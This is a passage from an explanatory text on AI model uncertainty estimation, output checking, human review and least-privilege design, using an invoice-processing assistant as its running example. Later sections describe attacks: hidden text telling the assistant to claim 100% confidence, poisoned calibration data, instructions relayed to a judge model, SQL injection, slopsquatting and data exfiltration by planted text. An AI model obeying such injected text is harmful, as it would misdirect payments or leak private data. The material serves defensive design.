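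Entropy quantifies this difference. The entropy of a set of probabilities is −Σ p·log₂ p, measured in bits, and for two outcomes it ranges from 0 (certainty) to 1 (an even split). The average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit in both cases. When every model predicts 50%, each model's own entropy is also 1 bit. When half the models predict 1% and half predict 99%, each model's entropy is only 0.08 bits, and the other 0.92 bits measure their disagreement. Models trained on the same faulty labels can still agree on a wrong answer.

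### Calibration

If a model is calibrated, the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure of the mismatch between confidence and accuracy is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers sort N answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of correct answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N)·|confidence_b − accuracy_b|,

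where n_b is the number of answers in bin b.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) found a large gap between a model's predicted and actual success rates. They had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it rated itself at least 50% likely to solve. The model gave a probability for each problem, then worked on them for about three weeks. The researchers excluded 13 problems that were already solved or badly stated. The model solved nine of the other 87, and a proof-checking program verified the solutions.

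| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Share solved | Gap | Gap × share of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 | 0.477 | 0.230 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 | 0.568 | 0.124 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 | 0.548 | 0.107 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 | 0.450 | 0.041 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.900 | 0.010 |

Before rounding, the last column adds up to an ECE of 0.513. The stated probabilities implied about 54 solutions. The experiment probably exaggerates the model's general overconfidence, because the model itself picked the problems with the highest estimates, which also tend to be the most inflated.

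Confidence estimates can have a low ECE without being useful. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can get an ECE of zero by always stating its overall accuracy. If ChatGPT had stated its overall accuracy of 10.3% for all 87 problems, it would have been perfectly calibrated, but nobody could have used its estimates to decide which problems to try first.

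Results on short questions are better but vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some were about facts that a model had almost no way of knowing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The researchers used the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability that the answer is correct and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Guessing among four options and stating 25% gives 0.1875 on average, and five of the 15 models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

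The Brier score also depends on accuracy, so similar scores can hide different abilities. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly and would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. The volunteer answered 70.5% correctly and would have scored 0.208 by stating 70.5% confidence every time. The volunteer therefore gained more by being more confident on the questions they answered correctly.

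### The effect of post-training

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that post-training makes them less so even when it improves accuracy. It also cites a finding that post-trained models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

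Rewarding only correct answers is enough to make a calibrated model overconfident. Suppose a base model answers a type of question with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and these answers are correct at the same rates. The model is calibrated, but it is right only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. Always answering A would be right 60% of the time, so training pushes the probability of A towards 100%, even though A is still correct only 60% of the time. Grading that rewards guessing adds to the problem.

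*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B's average confidence rose while it was being trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers. One measure of its calibration error also rose, from 0.312 to 0.362. Existing methods of preventing this reduced accuracy. But *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) reports better calibration with no loss of accuracy, on easier mathematics and multiple-choice tests.

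Developers can also correct a model's confidence after training. In temperature scaling, they divide the model's internal scores by a constant T before converting them into probabilities, and choose T to fit a set of cases with known answers. With two possible answers and T = 2, a probability of 95% becomes 81%. The correction doesn't change the order of the answers. If a commercial interface hides the internal scores, developers may have only the confidence that the model states in words. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites evidence that, after post-training from human feedback, this stated confidence can be more reliable than confidence calculated from the scores.

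### Selective prediction

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of cases the system answers, and should also lower the error rate on those cases. Suppose the company sorts 10,000 invoices by the assistant's confidence. The top 80% have an error rate of 0.05%, the next 15% have 1%, and the last 5% have 12%.

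| Invoices handled automatically | Error rate among them | Wrong payments | Invoices referred to a clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.79% | 79 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.20% | 19 | 500 |
| 80% | 0.05% | 4 | 2,000 |

Only the last policy meets the assistant's limit of 0.075%. Referring the worst 5% of invoices removes three-quarters of the errors, but meeting the limit takes four times as many referrals.

Selective prediction requires confidence estimates to rank cases well, but the estimates need not be accurate. ChatGPT's estimates scored 0.714 on the AUROC, the ranking measure used earlier for the sepsis models, where guessing gives 0.5. The model solved four of the 17 problems that it rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. Khaitan and colleagues conclude that the estimates can help decide where to spend computing time. However, ChatGPT solved only nine problems in total, and a random ranking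 would put at least four of them in the top 17 about 7% of the time.

### Semantic entropy

A language model assigns a probability to each token it produces, so low probabilities might seem a natural warning of errors. But "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different token sequences with the same meaning, and a model may be unsure only about the wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure uncertainty about the meaning instead:

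1. Sample several answers to the same question, ten in their main experiments.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a second language model judges.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and calculate the entropy of the groups. If the token probabilities are not available, use each group's share of the answers.

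*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives an example of the difference between token entropy and semantic entropy. A small Qwen model answered "D" to a question whose correct answer was B, with a token entropy of 0.000 bits, which indicates complete certainty. Five sampled answers to the question were D, A, B, D and C. Grouped by answer, they have shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so the semantic entropy is 1.922 bits, close to the maximum of 2 for four options.

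For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues had a model split the text into separate claims and, for each claim, write questions that it would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and measured how well these agreed with the original claim.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for telling right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true. Given a right answer and a wrong one, semantic entropy therefore still ranks them incorrectly about one time in five. Some mistakes come from how the method groups answers by meaning. When a model answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others, the method counted two meanings and flagged a correct answer as likely to be wrong. It also does not separate noise from lack of knowledge.

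Sampling ten answers and comparing their meanings takes much more computation than producing one. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a Bayesian estimate that needs 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance.

### Errors that the model repeats

Semantic entropy detects confabulations but misses errors that the model makes every time, as when the invoice assistant kept misreading the account number. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

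Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, isolated these repeated errors by sampling 15 answers per question and collecting the cases in which all 15 had the same wrong meaning as the model's standard answer. Across four models and two question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied and 0.36 to 0.54 on repeated ones. A score near or below 0.5 is expected for repeated errors because their entropy is about zero, the lowest possible, while some correct answers vary.

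In tests of models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as size increased, but errors that repeated across samples did not. Comparing samples therefore misses a growing share of the remaining errors. Reasoning may have a similar effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, without changing their parameters. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. For the smaller model on one mathematics test, the probability rose from 38% to 51%. But reasoning also made the models right more often. The share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were correct fell from 37% to 14% on average.

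A second model can help detect errors because different models often make different mistakes. Llama3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. Tan and colleagues fed the first model's answers into a second model and trained a small classifier on the second model's internal activity. Combining this with a similar classifier for the first model raised the AUROC on repeated errors in every test. With classifiers trained on trivia, for example, it rose from 0.73 to 0.83 for Llama3.1-8B on science questions. Unlike semantic entropy, this method needs training examples labeled as right or wrong.

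### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that it makes no assumptions about the model and very few about the data. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version. With 99 calibration cases and a 10% error target, it works as follows:

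1. Take 99 cases with known answers that the model did not train on.
2. Score each case as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, so a high score means a bad mistake.
3. Sort the scores and take number ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the cut-off, where n is the number of cases, α is the error target and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Here that is 100 × 0.9, or the 90th smallest score.
4. For a new case, list every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

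If the cut-off is 0.7, the list contains every answer with a probability of at least 30%. If a scan has probabilities of 50%, 35% and 15% for three diseases, the list contains the first two.

The proof assumes that the 99 old cases and the new one are exchangeable, which means that every order of the 100 cases is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, ignoring ties, so there is a 90% probability that it is among the 90 smallest, in which case the list contains the correct answer. The guarantee holds even if the model is bad, but the lists are then long.

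The 90% is an average over new cases and possible calibration sets. With only 99 calibration cases, the true rate for a hospital's particular set typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. The rate can also vary greatly between groups of patients. If 5% of scans come from portable machines, the lists might contain the right answer for only 14% of those scans and 94% of the others, because 0.05 × 14% + 0.95 × 94% = 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that the basic method's lists contain the right answer too rarely for hard groups and too often for easy ones. The hospital can calibrate each group separately if it has enough cases. A 10% error target needs at least nine cases per group, and the invoice assistant's target of 0.075% would need at least 1,333.

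An operator might decide to act whenever the list contains only one answer and refer the other cases to a person. The guarantee does not cover cases selected this way. If half the lists contain one answer and the other half contain every possible answer, the second half is never wrong. An overall error rate of 10% then means that 20% of the single-answer lists are wrong.

### Guarantees for factual claims

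A language model can write too many different answers to list, so Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, remove doubtful claims from a single answer until the rest is probably true. GPT-4 splits the answer into claims, and each claim is scored by how often it also appears in five new answers to the same question. For each calibration question, people check the claims, and a program finds the lowest score threshold that removes every false one. The program then chooses one of these thresholds to use on new answers. With 99 calibration questions and a 10% error target, it would choose the 90th smallest. If the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable, there is at least a 90% chance that everything left in the new answer is true.

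Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on 50 questions from each of three datasets. For short biographies, removing about half of the claims raised the share of GPT-4's answers with no false claims from roughly 25% to 80%. For questions that people had typed into Google, removing about a quarter of the claims raised that share from 78% to 93%.

An answer counts as true even if filtering has removed all its claims. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that strict factuality targets left many answers empty or uninformative, even though the models had received a reference text with the necessary information. They also found that small models built to check claims against a text scored them as well as large language models did, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

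### Changed populations and deliberate attackers

Calibration assumes that answers given at a certain confidence will continue to be right at the same rate. Distribution shift can change that rate, as when the vaccine in the earlier example made a disease rarer. A threshold for selective prediction has the same weakness, because its expected error rate comes from past data, such as last year's invoices. Changing a model's settings can also make a confidence signal misleading. Althoubi found that when a Qwen3 model gave its answer a higher probability, the answer was more likely to be correct with reasoning off, but more likely to be wrong with reasoning on.

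Semantic entropy relies on a model giving varying answers when it lacks the right information. If a supplier changes banks, an assistant that learned the old account number may repeat it in every sample, and the method would then miss the error. On unfamiliar kinds of question, though, semantic entropy did better than a classifier that Farquhar and colleagues had trained to recognise errors, because semantic entropy does not use patterns learned from earlier questions, which might not hold for new ones.

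Conformal prediction loses its guarantee when new cases are no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases. If portable machines come to produce half of the hospital's scans, the lists will contain the right answer in only 54% of cases, the average of 94% and 14%. Angelopoulos and Bates describe extensions that handle such changes, but these require an estimate of how the mix of inputs has changed. When Chen and colleagues calibrated the version for factual claims on GPT-4's claims and applied it to another model's, the share of fully true answers fell below the target, especially in mathematics.

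The researchers also replaced some of the true claims in the answers with plausible false ones, and the share of fully true answers dropped sharply. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data restored the target rate but left many more answers empty. This was a stress test rather than a real attack, since the researchers edited the claims directly. An operator preparing this way would have to guess how many false claims to expect, and an attacker can change that number at any time.

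An attacker may not need to change the estimate. Suppose a fraudster copies a real invoice and clearly prints his own account number on it. The assistant reads the number correctly in every sample, so its stated confidence is high, its semantic entropy is zero and its conformal list contains one answer. These methods miss the fraud because they only estimate whether the assistant has read the invoice correctly. An attacker who does want to change the estimate could add hidden text instructing the assistant to state 100% confidence.

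He could also corrupt the calibration data. If he adds 100 very easy cases to the 99 genuine ones, the cut-off becomes the 180th smallest of 199 scores. The planted cases have the 100 lowest scores, so the cut-off is only the 80th smallest genuine score, and the error rate on genuine cases rises from 10% to 20%. Or he could send thousands of barely legible invoices, which the assistant would correctly refer to the clerks, leaving them less time to examine his next one.

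## Checking outputs before they are used

A confidence estimate ranks outputs by how doubtful they are, but a check can find an error even in an output with a high confidence estimate. This suggests that nobody needs to trust a model if they can check its outputs. That argument assumes that a specification defines what counts as correct, that checking an output takes fewer resources than producing it, and that the checker does not share the producer's faults.

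### When a check can replace trust

An order number from the invoice assistant is correct if the company's database lists it with the same supplier and amount as the invoice, and a short program can check this. There is no such rule for a summary of a supplier's complaint, because whether an omission matters depends on what the reader wants to do about the complaint.

Checking an answer often takes much less time than producing it. Finding the prime factors of 8,051 by trying the primes in order takes 23 divisions, but multiplying 83 by 97 confirms the answer in one step. Checking is harder for research mathematics written in ordinary prose. OpenAI presented a model's attempts at ten research problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) and noted that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Suppose a person needs h minutes to do a job and c minutes to check a model's attempt,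 which is right with probability q. If the person redoes every failed attempt by hand, the average time is c + (1 − q)h, so the model saves time only if c is less than q·h. For an hour's job and a model that is right 30% of the time, the check has to take less than 18 minutes.

A clerk can independently check a supplier's account number that an AI assistant has read from an invoice by looking it up in a public register, because the register does not depend on the assistant's reading. In Mata v. Avianca, a New York lawyer who had used ChatGPT to find precedents instead asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it said yes. In 2023 the court fined him, a colleague and their firm $5,000 for submitting invented cases.

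### Formal proof checking

Formal mathematics comes closest to satisfying all three premises. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a person or a model writes a theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. It applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so a proof from an unreliable model is as trustworthy as any other once it passes.

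On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae reported in *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

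Formal checking can also be fairly quick. In September, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. Its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 hours to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*.

The kernel cannot check whether the theorem in the code is the one that people meant. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A faithful version requires a single point x whose value f(x) is at least as large as f(y) for every y. If the translator reverses the order of the quantifiers, the statement becomes "for every y there is an x with f(y) ≤ f(x)". Lean will accept a proof of this statement, which is trivially true because x can be y itself, even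 though it has nothing to do with maxima.

Careful experts make mistakes in translating theorems too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues spent ten months translating the main theorems of 50 papers into Lean by hand and reviewing them. Language models then audited the translations and found mistakes in 11 of the 50, which the team corrected before release. For seven other papers, the audit found that the published theorem itself lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one.

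A Lean proof may also use a different argument from the prose proof beside it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, which is true because the expression equals (x + 1)(x − 1)². They gave ChatGPT a proof with the wrong factors, (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. ChatGPT returned a valid proof with the right factors, so anyone who took it as confirmation of the original argument would have been misled.

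Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, but the corresponding Lean theorem requires five and so proves something weaker. They do not claim the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The theorem is therefore probably true, but mathematicians who want to reuse an intermediate result from the paper still have to check it themselves.

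Automatic translation seems to be less faithful when the original is wrong. In a test of *LeanSide* (2026), a system that translates students' proofs into Lean, experts judged that it handled 18 of 1,038 correct steps unfaithfully, compared with 22 of 117 incorrect ones. A common cause was that the system kept revising its translation until Lean accepted it, which corrected students' small mistakes.

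### Software tests

Most programs have no formal specification, so programmers run them on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. These tests miss faults that appear only on other inputs. Suppose a model writes a function that converts invoice amounts to the smallest unit of the currency by multiplying by 100. Tests in euros and dollars will pass, but the yen has no smaller unit in use, so a company that uses the function will pay ¥500,000 on an invoice for ¥5,000.

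Random tests find frequent faults much more easily than rare ones. A program that fails on one input in a thousand has a 37% chance of passing a thousand random tests. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) expanded the tests in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, by a factor of 80, and the pass rates of the models they measured fell by up to 28.9%.

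Tests also miss whatever their author did not think to specify. A program can pass every test and still send a copy of the company's data to a stranger. If the same model writes both the program and its tests, one misunderstanding can affect both. For example, a contract may require payment within 30 days of the invoice date. A model that counts from the day the invoice arrives will probably write a test that expects the same wrong deadline. Someone who writes the tests from the contract avoids this.

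### Format validation and escaping

Format validation checks the form of an output, such as whether an amount is a positive number or a date exists. It can sometimes also catch a misreading. An IBAN, the international format for bank account numbers, contains two check digits, chosen so that the whole number, after a standard rearrangement, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. If the assistant swaps digits a and b, in places worth 10^i and 10^j, the number changes by (a − b)(10^i − 10^j). If the digits differ, 97 never divides this change in a number as short as an IBAN, so the check catches every such swap. The check does not catch a fraudster's own account number, because that is also a valid IBAN.

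Some developers force a model to fill in a fixed form, which guarantees that the output has the right format, but its contents can still be wrong. If the form requires an order number and an invoice has none, the model has to supply something, so the form should allow "none" as an answer.

A model's output can also do damage if another program treats part of it as a command. Suppose the assistant's software updates an account by inserting the supplier's name into this database command:

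`UPDATE suppliers SET account = '…' WHERE name = '…'`

If a fraudster's invoice gives the supplier's name as `Acme' OR '1'='1`, the first quotation mark ends the name early in the SQL query. The query's condition becomes "the name is Acme, or 1 equals 1", which is true of every supplier, so the database gives them all the same account number. Parameterised queries, the standard fix for SQL injection, prevent this.

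Browsers have the same problem. If the clerk's web page inserts the assistant's summary directly into its code, any script in the summary runs with the clerk's access to the site. Escaping prevents this by replacing characters that have a special meaning, such as `<` with `&lt;`, so the browser displays the script as text instead of running it. Neither measure makes the summary or the account number correct.

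### Invented software packages

Programmers install packages of ready-made software by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can publish a malicious package under one of these names and wait for programmers to install it, which is known as slopsquatting.

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) had 16 models generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and compared the packages in them with lists of real ones. On average, 5.2% of the package references from commercial models and 21.7% of those from open models were invented. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names. When the researchers reran each of a set of prompts that had produced an invented name ten times, 43% of the names came back every time. An attacker can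 therefore find promising names to register by querying the models.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five newer models on the same prompts in April 2026. They invented names at rates from 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini), about the same as the commercial models of 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, the open model in the group, no longer did much worse than the others. Earlier versions of the preprint reported rates about a quarter higher, mainly because they counted some correct import statements as invented. The models could not search the web, so an agent that looks up names before using them may do better.

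A program can easily check whether a package name is in the registry, but an attacker can register an invented name, which makes it dangerous and also makes it pass the check. Churilov found that about 1% of the invented names were registered within six months, at least one of them with malware. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested models that run on a user's own computer and found that half of the packages their detector flagged were already on PyPI, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. It is much better to check against a list of packages the company has reviewed, with a hash of each approved version, because a stranger cannot add to that list.

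All five models in Churilov's test invented the same 104 names. These were under 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names, but by his counts they made up 42% of all the invented references. The models thus shared their most frequent mistakes, so asking another model may not be a good way to catch them.

### Classifiers and models as judges

When no fixed rule exists for checking an output, developers often have a trained classifier or a second language model judge it. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) measured how well model judges could tell whether 59 Lean statements matched their sources. The judges passed 46, and most human reviewers agreed about 44 of those. The judges rejected the other 13, but the reviewers considered three of those faithful. One of the 44 later turned out to be wrong, so the models and most of the reviewers had missed the same error.

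A judge's average error rate can be misleading, because its usefulness depends on how often it misses the errors that the model it checks actually makes. Suppose a model is wrong 5% of the time and a judge overlooks 10% of ordinary errors. If all the model's errors are ordinary, 0.5% of outputs are wrong and still pass. But if half the errors are misconceptions that the judge shares, and it overlooks 90% of those, 2.5% of outputs are wrong and still pass.

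Evidence on how many errors models share is mixed. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that on one set of benchmark results, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to have more similar errors, even if they came from different companies. But the Llama and Qwen models that Tan and colleagues compared seldom shared their repeated errors. The overlap probably depends on where the errors come from, since many developers train on the same misleading web pages. *M2F* (2026), which describes a system for translating mathematics into Lean, lets model reviewers help sort statements but requires a human expert to approve them, because such reviewers can fail in the same way.

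A model that judges an assistant's whole output also reads any instructions planted in it, so an attacker who can inject text into the assistant's input may be able to pass instructions to the judge too. A program that compares two account numbers does not have this weakness.

### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Companies often rely on a person to catch what automatic checks miss. But people tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when they could see that it is wrong, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), students monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit. Those without an automated aid noticed 97% of the critical events. Those with a usually reliable aid noticed only 59% of the events that it failed to announce, although they had the same instruments.

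Experienced reviewers are better at catching wrong outputs, but they still often miss them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify breast scans after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, about 80% of the radiologists' answers were right, regardless of experience. When it was wrong, that share fell to 20% for inexperienced radiologists, 25% for moderately experienced ones and 46% for the most experienced.

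If the invoice assistant makes 79 errors in 10,000 invoices, as in the earlier example, a clerk who checks every payment must catch more than 90% of them to meet the company's limit. Reading an account number is easier than reading a mammogram, so clerks may well do better than the radiologists. But they would see about 126 correct payments for each wrong one, which makes it hard to stay alert.

People who use coding agents can start to approve requests out of routine. Many of these agents ask for permission before they run a command, and Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its agent Claude Code approved 93% of these requests. Most of the requests may have been harmless, so the figure alone does not prove that users were careless. But Anthropic cited approval fatigue as a reason to offer a classifier that makes most of the decisions instead. In the company's tests, the classifier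 blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of a small set of real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic had also found that experienced users let the agent run without approvals more often than new users did, but also interrupted it more often. They may have switched from approving each step to supervising the agent more loosely.

### More code than people can review

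On software teams, programmers submit their changes as "pull requests", which their teammates usually review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling their output with AI. By April 2026 the average developer submitted 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The total number of changes grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

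| Share of changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19% | 84% |

Human reviewers commented on about two-thirds more changes than before. But the total number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, and the number without a human comment roughly quadrupled.

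The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so quality did not suddenly collapse. He, Agarwal and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and maintenance problems. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the company was unusually enthusiastic about AI and developers chose when to adopt the tools.

Evidence suggests that reviewing AI-written code takes more effort per change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Automated review may not relieve the pressure. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no link between using automated review and having less difficulty keeping up. Some teams have given up human review altogether.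 The same paper quotes one company, StrongDM, as instructing its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Humans reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and this rate held steady throughout the period studied. The rate for changes that showed signs of AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight, which suggests that a small number of very productive contributors caused it.

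### Fabricated citations in court

Lawyers keep submitting court cases invented by language models, even though these are among the easiest errors to check. A citation specifies a court, a year and a page, so a lawyer can look it up in minutes in a legal database, which does not share the language model's faults. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains a public list of court decisions that deal with material fabricated by AI. It contained about 500 cases in November 2025 and had passed 1,000 by the spring of 2026. Many involve people who represented themselves, but many others involve lawyers.

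The list can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI and the list leaves out fabrications that no court noticed. It does show that people don't always check outputs they could check. It also contains little information about real cases cited for something they do not support, which take longer to detect because someone has to read the decision.

### Making human review work

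Reviewers need enough time for each case. If a careful comparison takes three minutes, checking 10,000 invoices a month takes 500 hours, which is the work of about three full-time clerks. If confidence scores can pick out the 2,000 most doubtful invoices, checking only those takes 100 hours. A single clerk assigned all 10,000 is likely to approve many without checking them carefully.

Reviewers also need evidence that does not come from the model. A clerk who sees only the assistant's summary can judge whether it looks plausible, but not whether it matches the invoice. Forming an opinion before seeing the model's answer also helps. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that forced people to think first, for example by making them decide before the system showed its suggestion. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations of the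 suggestions did, though people liked them less. The clerk could type the account number from the original invoice and let a program compare it with the assistant's reading. To catch a fraudster's invoice, the program would also have to compare the number with a register that the assistant cannot change.

Finally, reviewers have to be able to say no. If the company judges its clerks by how many payments they release each day, every refusal counts against them. There is little direct experimental evidence on this point, but Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in a later experiment that students made fewer automation-related errors if they had to account for the accuracy of their decisions. Clerks who are held accountable but have no authority to stop a payment would only be blamed for errors they could not prevent.

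A company can test whether its review works by planting invoices with known errors in the queue and blocking their payment afterwards. If clerks catch all of 100 planted errors, the company can be 95% confident that they catch at least 97% of errors of that kind. The planted errors have to resemble real ones and be about as rare, because clerks who see a wrong invoice every few minutes will be more alert than those who see one a day.

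## Limiting what untrusted data can make a system do

Reviewers and automatic checks miss some wrong outputs, and no known training makes a model ignore every planted instruction. Designers can therefore assume that the model will sometimes make mistakes or follow planted instructions, and limit what the system can do as a result. If the invoice assistant cannot change a supplier's bank account, an injected instruction to do so fails even when the model tries to follow it.

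### Least privilege and isolation

Least privilege means giving a component only the access its task needs. The invoice assistant has to read the inbox, look up purchase orders and supplier records, and queue payments. It doesn't have to change account numbers, so the company can give it a database login that lets it read but not change them. The assistant can save what it reads from invoices in a separate table that the comparison never uses, so it can no longer confirm a misread account number against its own earlier mistake.

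A login that suits one task may give an assistant more access than another task needs. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions someone has authorised. For example, when a clerk asks only for a list of unpaid invoices, the software can give the assistant a temporary login that cannot queue payments.

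Limits on amounts work similarly. Suppose the payment software queues at most €50,000 a day for the assistant. If the company always discovers a fraud within three working days, it can lose at most €150,000, however the fraudster words his e-mails. The company can calculate this maximum without estimating how often attacks succeed.

Isolation keeps a compromised component from reaching the others. The company might open attachments in a sandbox, an environment with no network connection and no access to company files, so that a malicious attachment can damage only the sandbox. But the text of the invoice has to leave the sandbox to be useful, and any injection in the text leaves with it. The company therefore also needs a rule about what that text may influence.

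### Biba's integrity rule

Kenneth Biba, an engineer at MITRE, published such a rule in 1977. Military computer security models of the time kept classified data from flowing to people without clearance. Biba wanted to keep low-trust data from flowing into high-trust programs and files, so he gave each program and each piece of data an integrity level. Under his strict policy, a program may read only data at its own level or higher, and may write only to its own level or lower. Because no read or write can move data to a higher level, no sequence of them can either.

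Another of his policies lets a program read anything, but lowers the program's level to that of the least trusted data it has read.

Either policy would stop the invoice assistant from working as a single program, because queuing payments requires a high level and strangers' e-mails have a low one. Under the strict policy, a program that queues payments could not read the e-mails. Under the more flexible policy, it could read an e-mail but could not queue a payment afterwards. The company can split the work between several programs, or provide a controlled way to raise the level of particular data, which security engineers call endorsement. For example, a clerk endorses a new account number by phoning the supplier to confirm it.

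### Two rules of thumb

Tracing every flow of data through a system takes a lot of work, so many developers use a short rule instead. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, warns against giving an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world all at once. Planted text can make such an agent look up private data and send it to the attacker, even just by loading an image from the attacker's website. Users can create this combination by accident when they connect tools from different suppliers. One tool for the code-hosting service GitHub had all three by itself, because it could read public bug reports, open private code and publish proposed changes.

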